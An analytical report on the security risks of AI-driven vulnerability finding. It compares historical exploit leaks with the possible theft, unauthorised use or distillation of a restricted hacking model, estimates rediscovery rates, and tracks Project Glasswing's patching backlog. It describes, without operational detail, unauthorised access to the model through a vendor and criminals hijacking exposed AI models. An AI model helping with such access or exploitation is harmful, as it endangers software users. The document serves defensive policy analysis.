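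Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, stole the agency's hacking tools on 20 April 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that the employee took at least 180 gigabytes. WikiLeaks began publishing the material, which it called Vault 7, on 7 March 2017, 321 days after the theft. The Justice Department describes grave damage to American intelligence and a cost to the CIA of hundreds of millions of dollars, but no wave of attacks on the public like WannaCry. One likely reason is that WikiLeaks mainly published documents and descriptions of tools, while the Shadow Brokers published working exploits.

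Using a hacking tool can also leak it, because the target may be able to capture and copy it. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that an espionage group of that name attacked a target in Hong Kong with Equation Group tools on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The attack relied on two zero-days. Microsoft fixed one in March 2017 and the other in March 2019, after Symantec reported it. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack, and finds less support for other explanations. Check Point Research describes Buckeye as Chinese and found that a second Chinese group had copies of Equation Group exploit files, which it could use without rebuilding them.

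Other tools leaked because somebody sold them. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, under written contracts that included payments for follow-on support. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government.

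Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a set of 23 iPhone exploits, also called Coruna, through three groups in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put it on a very large number of fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. The security company iVerify called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google does not know how Coruna changed hands, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

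Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant developed at least part of Coruna, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The Justice Department has not named the components that Williams sold, so a connection between the two cases is plausible but unproven.

Coruna's victims were also running old software. In January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit, Apple fixed the newest browser flaw the kit used to break in. Help Net Security's *Coruna* adds that most of the other flaws were years old and that Apple had fixed most or possibly all of them.

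### When the harm came

| Tool | Outsiders had it by | Fix released | Mass attacks began |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017, 59 days after the fix |
| Buckeye's exploit tool | 31 March 2016 | March 2017 and March 2019 | None in Symantec's account |
| Hacking Team's first Flash exploit | 5 July 2015 | 8 July 2015 | 6 July 2015, 2 days before the fix |
| CIA tools (Vault 7) | 20 April 2016 | Varied by tool | None in the Justice Department's account |
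| Coruna | Summer 2025 | January 2024 (newest browser flaw) | Late 2025, almost two years after the fix |

Mass attacks came after someone published a working exploit or criminals acquired it. Publication led to mass attacks within a day in one case and within four weeks in another. Symantec reports only a handful of attacks with Buckeye's tools, although it does not know who used them after the group seemed to disappear in mid-2017. Wider use would have made discovery more likely. For an ordinary computer owner, a quiet theft by spies is much less dangerous than a public leak, at least until the spies lose the tool themselves.

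These cases are a biased sample because they include only leaks that somebody noticed. The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks announced theirs. Google obtained the complete Coruna kit only because criminals used it so widely. Symantec published its account of Buckeye about three years after the group's first known use of Equation Group tools, and a more careful group might never have been noticed. The known cases therefore understate how often tools leak and overstate the harm from a typical leak. Nobody can calculate a leak rate from them either, because agencies do not publish how many exploits they have kept safe.

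### Stolen weights

An exploit is a small file that works on its own, but only against particular versions of one program, and it stops working on each machine once the owner installs the patch. A model's weights are a far larger file and need expensive servers to run, but a thief can use them to search any software for new flaws, which no patch can prevent.

A model's large file size makes it harder to steal, but not impossible. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 to 640 gigabytes when stored at one or two bytes each. That is about two to four times as much data as the CIA employee stole.

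The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave approved researchers their own copies of the weights, so any one of them could leak the whole model. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Glasswing's members use Mythos Preview remotely and do not receive the weights, so a thief would have to take them from Anthropic or from a company that hosts the model. The LLaMA leak is therefore a strong argument against handing out copies, but it is little help in judging how safe a hosted model is.

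How much a theft shortens the defenders' lead depends on whether and how soon the thief publishes what was stolen. WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's tools 321 days after they were stolen. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April 2026 and waited as long, they would have published it in February 2027, months after comparable open-weight models appeared. Only the thief, probably a government with its own servers, would have gained much. But if the thief had published the model within a week, as happened with LLaMA, defenders would have lost nearly all of their lead over every attacker.

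Buckeye's method also has a rough counterpart in distillation. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined*, argues that industrial-scale distillation turns ordinary paid access into a permanent channel for copying a model's abilities. If the developer blocks one account, whoever is copying the model can move to another account or to a reseller. A restricted release has few accounts, so each one is more valuable to them.

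### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction failed in this way on its first day. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They were not among the 40-plus organisations that Anthropic had chosen (Tech Brew, 2026).

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group worked out where Anthropic hosted the model, helped by information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group still had access two weeks after the announcement. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed that the group had used the model regularly, "though not for cybersecurity purposes".

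There is good evidence that they had access, including screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and, as The Next Web reported, had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The evidence that they did no hacking is weaker, since it comes from a person familiar with the group. The case is also another example of the bias in known leaks, because these users showed a reporter what they had, while criminals with the same access would have had good reason to hide it.

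Unauthorised use does less damage than stolen weights because the developer still runs the model. The developer can read and limit requests, and can close the intruder's account once it identifies it. But the intruder keeps whatever the model has already produced, and a model that can build a complete exploit overnight could produce many in two weeks.

Criminals already look for other people's AI access on a large scale. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to find and take over models that their owners had left exposed. They used the models to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. The same kind of search could find a Glasswing member's access if it were poorly protected, though the models in this case were not restricted hacking models.

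### Leaked lists of unpatched flaws

A leaked list of flaws would most closely resemble the older leaks, because it is small, easy to copy and useful without the model that produced it. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, so a single theft could expose many zero-days.

Tsyrklevich found that Hacking Team's leaked archive exposed the catalogues of two brokers, with short descriptions of exploits they had for sale. One broker had encrypted its messages, but Hacking Team's staff forwarded them unencrypted. Most entries revealed little, although Tsyrklevich thought one was detailed enough that a reader might be able to reconstruct some of the flaws. A bug report has to contain more detail than a catalogue entry, because the maintainer needs to find and fix the mistake.

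Someone who steals a list of software flaws still has to turn each flaw into an exploit. In April 2026, few people could have done that quickly for hundreds of flaws. Since late August, GLM-5.3 has been able to do part of the work, so a list stolen now is more dangerous than the same list would have been in April.

Unlike stolen weights, a leaked list of flaws loses its value as people install patches. The finder can warn the maintainers, as the NSA warned Microsoft. But Microsoft had a large security team and only a few flaws to fix. A warning about thousands of flaws would reach hundreds of projects at once, including some run by volunteers, and installing the fixes would take longer still. The damage would depend on whose list leaked. A member's list mostly covers the software that member builds or uses, while Anthropic's own records cover about a thousand open-source projects.

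### How more members raise the risk

Every organisation that joins a restricted release adds staff, accounts and computers through which something could leak. Suppose each organisation has a probability p of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of n organisations leaks that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Glasswing began with roughly 50 organisations and grew to about 200 in June. The table uses a p of 1%, chosen only for illustration, and a p of 0.1%. For the 143 days before GLM-5.3's release, the exponent n is multiplied by 143/365.

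| Organisations | One year, p = 1% | 143 days, p = 1% | One year, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 17.9% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 54.5% | 18.1% |

If each member organisation has a 1% chance of a leak each year, expanding from 50 to 200 members raises the yearly chance of at least one leak from about 40% to about 87%. Nobody knows the true chance per member, and the results depend heavily on it. Still, a group of organisations can be risky even when each one is very safe.

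Leaks at different organisations are unlikely to be independent, because the organisations share cloud companies, contractors and software. In the extreme case, where all 200 could leak only through one shared supplier, the yearly chance of a leak would be 1% instead of 86.6%, but a leak would affect all of them at once. If the average stays at 1% but some members are much weaker than others, the chance of at least one leak is higher than the table shows. Attackers can raise it further by concentrating on the weakest members.

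The formula also leaves out the developer and its suppliers. The group that got into Mythos Preview came in through one of Anthropic's vendors, with help from a breach at another company. It could have done so even if Glasswing had had only five members.

Members never hold the model's weights, so adding more members mainly increases the risk of unauthorised use and of leaked lists of flaws. The scanning service that Anthropic introduced in August reduces part of this risk, because a thief who breaks into a customer's systems gets a list of flaws in that customer's code but no access to the model.

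## How often two parties find the same flaw

Attackers can also learn about a flaw without a leak, by finding it themselves. When two parties independently find the same flaw, researchers call it rediscovery, or a bug collision. The rediscovery rate is the share of a set of flaws that someone else finds within a stated period. In studies of human researchers, the rate ranged from under 1% in three months to 22% for one product. AI models that search the same code probably find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, but nobody seems to have published a rate for them.

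The rediscovery rate affects how much defenders gain by fixing a flaw early. Suppose a member of Project Glasswing finds a flaw in April and users install the fix in September. The fix prevents no attacks if no attacker would ever have found the flaw, and it comes months too late if an attacker finds the flaw a week after the defender does. The head start helps only with flaws that attackers would find after September. Defenders therefore want few rediscoveries during the head start. Once attackers have a comparable model, defenders are better off if it mostly finds flaws that have already been fixed.

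### Two studies of human researchers

Two groups tried to measure how often two parties find the same flaw in 2017, largely because the US government had to decide which flaws to keep secret for its own use. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, found a low rate. It used an anonymous company's data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The public still did not know about more than half of the underlying flaws.

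In the median year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that the company was keeping secret. Ablon and Bogart got a median of 0.87% when they used 90-day periods, and 40% when they treated all 14 years as one period. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

The second study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found higher rates of rediscovery in software makers' own bug records. The Harvard researchers collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it. In one case, a volunteer reported a Chrome flaw on 3 February 2011 and a Microsoft employee reported the same one 11 days later.

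Overall, more than one party found 12.7% of the flaws. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system (77 of 352) and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library (2 of 57).

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. The first version, from July, had counted some reports that Chrome's automated testing system or a single person had filed twice. The researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and removed them, which lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates slightly. They still counted a flaw if the testing system and an outsider had both found it, reasoning that attackers can use such tools too.

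More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This is partly because hardly anyone has a reason to report a flaw again once the software maker has published a patch, so the records mostly show rediscoveries that happened before the patch. But people also tend to look in the same place at the same time. Several of the Android duplicates were related to Stagefright, a well-publicised group of flaws in the way Android handled media files. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within a few days of each other.

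The two studies' results differ mainly because they compared different groups. Ablon and Bogart compared a private exploit company with the public. They suggest that such companies look for different flaws and use different methods, since automated testing often finds different mistakes than a person reading code does. Herr and colleagues compared people reporting flaws in the same product, often with similar tools and competing for the same rewards. That is closer to the situation in which attackers and defenders both run capable AI models, so their rates are probably the better starting point for the period after attackers catch up.

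RAND's sample has serious weaknesses. It came from a single company in the exploit business, which benefits if people believe that collisions are rare, because secret flaws then look less dangerous. It excluded another 20 to 30 flaws as too sensitive, and outsiders cannot inspect the rest. The larger problem is that Ablon and Bogart wanted to know how often an adversary finds the same flaw but had no data on adversaries' discoveries, so they used public discoveries, which they acknowledged were a weak substitute.

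Outsiders can check most of the Harvard data, but it also omits unreported discoveries. A criminal who finds a flaw in Chrome does not report it to Google, so both rates could be too low.

### From yearly rates to the defenders' lead

If outsiders find a share r of a set of flaws each year at a constant pace, the share they find in t days is 1 − (1 − r)^(t/365). Glasswing's first members had a lead of at least 143 days. At RAND's yearly rate of 5.76%, outsiders would find about 2.3% of the flaws in that time, or about 230 of the first 10,000 serious flaws Glasswing's partners found.

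The result depends on which human-era figure goes into the calculation:

| Figure used | Share found by others in 143 days | Out of 10,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 0.87% in 90 days | 1.4% | 140 |
| RAND, 5.76% in a year | 2.3% | 230 |
| RAND, average life of 6.9 years | 5.5% | 550 |
| Harvard, 12.7% before the patch | up to 12.7% | up to 1,270 |

The first three rows differ by a factor of four, even though they come from the same study. An average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5% of flaws become public each year, more than twice the yearly rate of 5.76% that Ablon and Bogart report. This may be partly because 5.76% is a median of yearly figures that varied widely, while the average life comes from a model of the exploits' survival over the whole period. The last row is an upper limit because the Harvard rate has no fixed period, though most of the collisions happened early.

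Even at the highest of these rates, almost nine out of ten flaws would be known only to the defenders who found them. Many of the people who rediscovered the rest would be honest researchers, whose reports may speed up fixes. If these rates still held, attackers would rediscover few of Glasswing's flaws before they had a comparable model.

Both studies found that rediscovery, when it happens, tends to come early. Several people quickly find the easy flaws, and the ones that remain are harder, so the rate falls as flaws age. Claude Mythos Preview nevertheless found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which this pattern would have suggested was one of the safest to leave alone. A flaw's long survival shows that it was hard for past searchers to find, but it's a poor guide to what a new kind of searcher will find.

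A yearly average also obscures any change in the rate when attackers get a similar model. Until late August 2026, most attackers had only weaker models and older tools, so a rate measured when humans did most of the searching may have been roughly right. Z.ai then published GLM-5.3, and anyone who could run it could search the same open-source projects as Glasswing. Developers train their models on much the same public code and security writing. Anthropic has also described its search procedure, in which many copies of the model each start from a different file and a later step filters the results. An attacker who uses a similar model and procedure is likely to find many of the same flaws.

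### Whether defenders can run out of flaws to fix

Fixing flaws early does less good if there are so many that attackers can always find another. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2005, when Eric Rescorla contended that finding and patching flaws has little long-term value (as recounted by Herr and colleagues). His conclusion follows if fixing one flaw barely reduces the number left and attackers were unlikely to find that one anyway.

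Andy Ozment replied the same year with evidence on both points. In Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, just under 8% of flaws had more than one credited finder, so collisions were not negligible. Ozment also used reliability models to estimate the total number of flaws in an operating system from the BSD family, which includes OpenBSD. These models estimate how many faults remain in a product from the decline in new faults found each month during testing.

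Ablon and Bogart point out that RAND's low collision rate could mean that flaws are dense, so that another one usually exists, or that each flaw is very hard to find, or both. The difference matters for a restricted release because, if flaws are dense, attackers who get a capable model can use ones that defenders missed. If flaws are few but hard to find, defenders who get the model first could remove most of them before attackers catch up.

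The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of the total. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking a first catch, releasing it and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a program contains N flaws. Defenders find n1 of them, attackers find n2, and m flaws are in both sets. If the attackers' finds are a random sample, the share that defenders also found (m/n2) should be about the same as the defenders' share of all flaws (n1/N). Rearranging gives:

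N = n1 × n2 / m

If defenders find 1,000 flaws, attackers find 500 and 50 are the same, the estimate is 1,000 × 500 / 50 = 10,000.

The 50 shared flaws are 5% of the 1,000 that defenders found and 10% of the 500 that attackers found. RAND reported the first kind of rediscovery rate, but the second measures how much protection early repair gives. If defenders fix all 1,000 of their flaws in time, attackers still have 450. At the same 5% rate, defenders would have to find and fix about 5,000 flaws to take away half of what attackers find.

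That calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but some are easier to find than others. Suppose instead that the program has 20,000 flaws, 2,000 easy to find and 18,000 hard. Defenders find 800 easy ones and 200 hard ones, while attackers find 400 easy ones and 100 hard ones. If both sides search at random within each group, they will both find about 161 of the same flaws, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 3,100, less than a sixth of the true number.

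So a large overlap between the flaws that similar models find would not prove that defenders had found nearly every flaw in the program. In this example, defenders found 32% of the flaws that attackers found, but only 5% of all the flaws. The overlap would still help defenders who had installed their fixes, but it would increase the risk from flaws they had found and not yet patched, because attackers would be much more likely to find those than a random flaw.

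Recent results from heavily examined software suggest that one good search doesn't find everything. Most come from AISLE, the AI security company whose comparison with Mythos was reported by Axios. Stanislav Fort, a founder of the company, counts 23 zero-days that OpenSSL disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026 in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. AISLE found 20 of them, and some were more than 25 years old. It also found three flaws in FreeBSD, another free operating system, after Anthropic had finished its work there. Outsiders can check these counts because the projects' public advisories name the finders.

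The FreeBSD result also shows how easily someone could misuse the formula. The project had already patched Anthropic's showcase flaws before AISLE started, so AISLE could hardly have found those again. If someone ignored those patches, the formula would seem to imply an unlimited number of flaws, because Anthropic and AISLE each had three credited flaws and none in common.

Developers also keep adding flaws. The code of curl, a program that transfers data between machines, is among the most closely examined, and its creator has said that each line has been rewritten an average of four times in 25 years. Defenders may be able to find all the old flaws in a program and still have to search its new code indefinitely.

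### Other models on flaws that Mythos Preview found

The most direct way to estimate how often two models find the same flaw is to give one model the code in which the other has found a flaw. Several people did this in 2026 with flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Their tests were small, and the results depended mostly on how much help the second model got.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the FreeBSD function containing a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. All eight recognised the flaw, including a model with only 3.6 billion active parameters. Fort had chosen the function for them and explained where its data came from, so the test left out most of the search.

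The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of the models identified how all its parts fit together, and another classified the code as sound.

The models also raised many false alarms. Fort gave six of them the patched FreeBSD code three times each. Only one correctly found no flaw in all three runs, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that flags all code as vulnerable will "rediscover" any flaw, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

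AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, reported that the company's scanning program could find the FreeBSD flaw with small models that were not told where to look. *System Over Model, Tested*, an outsider's attempt to reproduce this, describes scans of about 50 files, some 20,000 lines of code, with two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Neither scan reported the flaw. One model wrongly dismissed it, and the other detected it too inconsistently for the program to keep the finding.

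The result changed when the test was repeated. The first model found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file that contained it, and the second model's finding survived in 11 of 14 further checks. False alarms remained the larger problem. Of the 30 supposedly confirmed flaws from the first model's full scan, only one was real, and it was not the flaw in question. An additional filter cut the 30 to five, and in separate tests it kept the FreeBSD flaw each time. The experiments cost about $12 in total.

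*Will It Mythos?* (2026) ran a tougher test, using nine flaws from Anthropic's public list. Each model got the right file but no hint about the flaw, and had one attempt per flaw. All of them did worse than the author expected. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, was among the best and found four of the nine, although it got some extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing. The author also left out any flaw that Claude Opus could not recognise when told exactly where to look, so the hardest of Mythos Preview's finds may be missing.

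One attempt per flaw is a poor measure of what a determined attacker would find. A model with a 5% chance of finding a flaw in one run has a 92% chance of finding it at least once in 50 independent runs. Attackers can repeat runs, and they can tolerate more false alarms than a maintainer can, because they need only one flaw that works and can discard the rest, while a maintainer has to read every report. However, none of these tests measures how often a model would find the flaw while searching a whole operating system.

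The tests suggest that by mid-2026 other models could find a large part of the flaws Mythos Preview found, but not some of the subtler ones. They do not give a usable rate of overlap, because the flaws came from the small set that Anthropic had made public and the models tested were older and weaker than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the overlap is probably larger today.

In at least one case outside a staged test, two parties found the same flaw. OpenSSL's release of 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, credited Anthropic with one flaw. According to Fort, AISLE had reported the same flaw 63 days earlier and written the fix. The release credited AISLE with four others, so the shared flaw was Anthropic's only credited find and one of AISLE's five. These numbers are far too small to estimate a rate, but they show that at least one flaw Anthropic found was already within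 reach of a small company using widely available models.

There may have been more such cases. In June, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that some projects had apparently released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw to them. Either the maintainers or another researcher had found it first. Garrity also estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog of possible flaws at the pace of its first two months. Other researchers would probably find many of them in that time, and attackers might too.

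### What counts as a duplicate in Glasswing's records

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had marked about 1,654 of 37,966 findings (4.4%) as duplicates, up from two in early September. VulnCheck thought the increase confirmed an earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

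Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore don't provide what would be the first large measurement of rediscovery in the age of AI. Their number rose suddenly because Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had reported were repeats of its other findings, then marked them as duplicates and stopped counting them in its totals.

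The 4.4% also uses the wrong total. The 37,966 findings include every candidate Anthropic's models flagged, before anyone had checked it. Anthropic marks duplicates only in its ledger, a public list of findings it has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), so duplicates made up about 22.5% of its entries.

The 22.5% share shows how often Anthropic's searches led back to the same flaw. It weakly supports the idea that similar models find the same mistakes. One mistake can make a program crash in several places, and each crash can look like a separate flaw until someone traces the cause. Anthropic's models are also more like each other than like a Chinese model, and they may scan the same code again before anyone has fixed it. An attacker's rediscovery rate could be well below 22.5%, but the ledger doesn't show how far below.

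Anthropic also records cases where outsiders found the same flaw, but it labels them differently. It withdraws some entries because the flaw was already known, and it marks some published reports as covering an issue someone else had reported separately. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries, but Anthropic also withdraws findings that were mistaken or that it has edited and relisted. It has not published a separate total for flaws that outsiders found first.

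Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It gives no figure for the rate, but Anthropic sees more vulnerability reports than almost anyone else, and it changed its disclosure rules in response. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days before publication for high or critical severity flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90 days for all of them.

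The Harvard data suggest that even 30 days leaves a good deal of time for a second party to find the same flaw. If 60% of rediscoveries come in the first month, about 6% of the Chrome flaws and 13% of the Android flaws had a second finder by then. A shorter deadline reduces the danger only if maintainers can meet it. Otherwise Anthropic may publish a flaw that nobody has fixed. It expects some repairs to take longer, such as those in critical infrastructure or in technical standards that many products share, and plans to agree on separate schedules for them.

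## How long it takes to turn a found flaw into an installed fix

After someone finds a flaw, other people have to confirm and report it, write and release a fix, and install that fix. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps. Claude Mythos Preview could find a flaw and build an exploit for it overnight. But by 2 November 2026, maintainers had probably fixed fewer than half of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 22 May. By one measure, companies then take a median of 107 days to install a fix for a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. Software makers that search their own code can be much quicker. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

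### What the Glasswing figures count

As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic scans open-source software itself and publishes a dashboard of the results. The dashboard starts with candidates, all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that the models produce. Six outside security firms review some candidates by reproducing the problem and judging how serious it is. Anthropic or one of the firms then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, who write a patch. Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" once the maintainers know about it, even though the public does not.

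The September figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which collected them from the dashboard and Anthropic's public ledger.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | – | 6,009 |
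| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | – | 3,635 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

In November VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, compared the 217 fixes in the ledger with all 37,966 candidates and wrote that this looked like a staggering failure. The comparison gives a repair rate of 0.6%, but it is unfair because nobody had checked most of the candidates, and maintainers cannot fix a flaw they have not heard about. The ledger also undercounts fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with the dashboard and found that the 217 are only part of the dashboard's 629 patches.

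The ledger lists another 4,866 flaws as disclosed, which with the 217 patched ones makes 5,083, almost exactly the number Anthropic had reported. The other 412 patched flaws must be among those listed as disclosed, probably because Anthropic hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck's statement that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November has the same problem, since the dashboard's count rose by 208.

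The fairest denominator for the patch rate is the number of flaws reported to maintainers, who had patched 12.4% of them by November. That is about 20 times VulnCheck's rate, but 4,458 reports still had no known patch.

VulnCheck found 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) that credit Anthropic. The dashboard lists 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. A single flaw can have both. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing either, so these counts miss some fixes.

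These figures leave out the flaws that Glasswing's partners find in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws across the programme between April and July. Open-source scanning had added only about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. The numbers come from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. They don't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

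Outsiders can follow only about 4% of the verified flaws from discovery to patch. Both main accounts of that 4% come from interested parties. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that its November article ends with an advertisement for its products. Anthropic runs the programme and decides what its dashboard counts.

### Finding and confirming flaws

Finding flaws was already quick before Mythos Preview. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times faster with Mythos Preview than before.

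People cannot check candidate flaws as fast as models find them. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's models produced about 91 new candidates a day, and the outside firms reviewed about 27. The number of unreviewed candidates grew from roughly 21,100 to 31,600. At that pace, the firms would need about three years to review them all, even if the models found nothing more. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck.

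The most serious flaws should wait less, because Anthropic gives priority to those of high and critical severity. But its models tend to rate flaws too highly, and prioritizing saves little time if nearly all of them are rated urgent. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4%. Garrity compared the ratings in the ledger in September and found a larger gap. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

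A confirmed flaw may wait again before anyone reports it. As of May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers and had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. A careful report takes work because the reviewer has to check whether a fix already exists and explain the flaw in detail. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before they received Anthropic's report.

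GitHub and Microsoft ran into the same problem in a pilot project called Codename MDASH. They turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

In October Anthropic launched a free service that sends its models' findings straight to projects that sign up, without outside review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the company had by then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The November dashboard shows only 3,225 direct reports because Anthropic had since stopped counting duplicates.

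This removes the wait for a reviewer but leaves maintainers to check the findings, which can be a lot of work. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, said in November that Anthropic had sent the project 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, nine were still awaiting a decision. The project had rejected 19 of the other 25, or 76%, because they did not describe vulnerabilities, and the remaining six described minor ones. The outside firms had rejected only 5.8% of the findings they reviewed.

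These rates measure different things. VulnCheck links the curl reports to OSS Scanner, so the firms had probably not reviewed them. The firms also apply a looser test, checking whether a bug is real rather than whether it puts users at risk, as a maintainer would. Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if the maintainer will not fix it, for example because normal use never reaches the faulty code. Curl also has fewer real flaws left to find than an average project because it has already been scrutinized so much. But 76% is the more relevant figure for maintainers, because they have to read the rejected reports too.

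Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, which saves it the work of keeping them secret. Stenberg said in May that hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" findings by Mythos Preview to one low-severity flaw.

### Writing the patch

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that high or critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is longer, because an average taken so early includes mostly the quick repairs. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them, and nobody yet knew how long the other 455 would take.

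Maintainers dealt with the serious flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws and 2% of the rest (22 of 1,066).

Anthropic offered three reasons for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were still within their 90-day deadline, and the company expected many more patches soon. It was probably also undercounting patches, since maintainers do not always announce that a patch fixes a security flaw. And the reports were arriving in a system that already had more work than it could handle.

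The later figures provide a test of the first reason. The last of the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May reached its 90-day deadline on 20 August. Even if all 629 patches on the November dashboard were for flaws in that first group, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of the group after at least 164 days. Some of the 1,596 reports were duplicates, and removing them at the ledger's overall rate of 22.5% raises the maximum to 51%. The real share is almost certainly lower, because maintainers very likely patched some of the roughly 3,500 flaws reported later.

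The estimate could also be too high. Outside firms had not reviewed 1,129 of the first 1,596 reports, so some were false alarms that needed no patch, and Anthropic may not know about every patch that was made. Even so, five months or more is much more realistic than two weeks for a typical report.

The backlog of reported flaws without a known patch is also growing. It rose from about 1,500 on 22 May to almost 4,500 on 2 November, as Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and its count of patched flaws by about three. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports as of May and 71% as of November, although many of the reports in the November count were recent.

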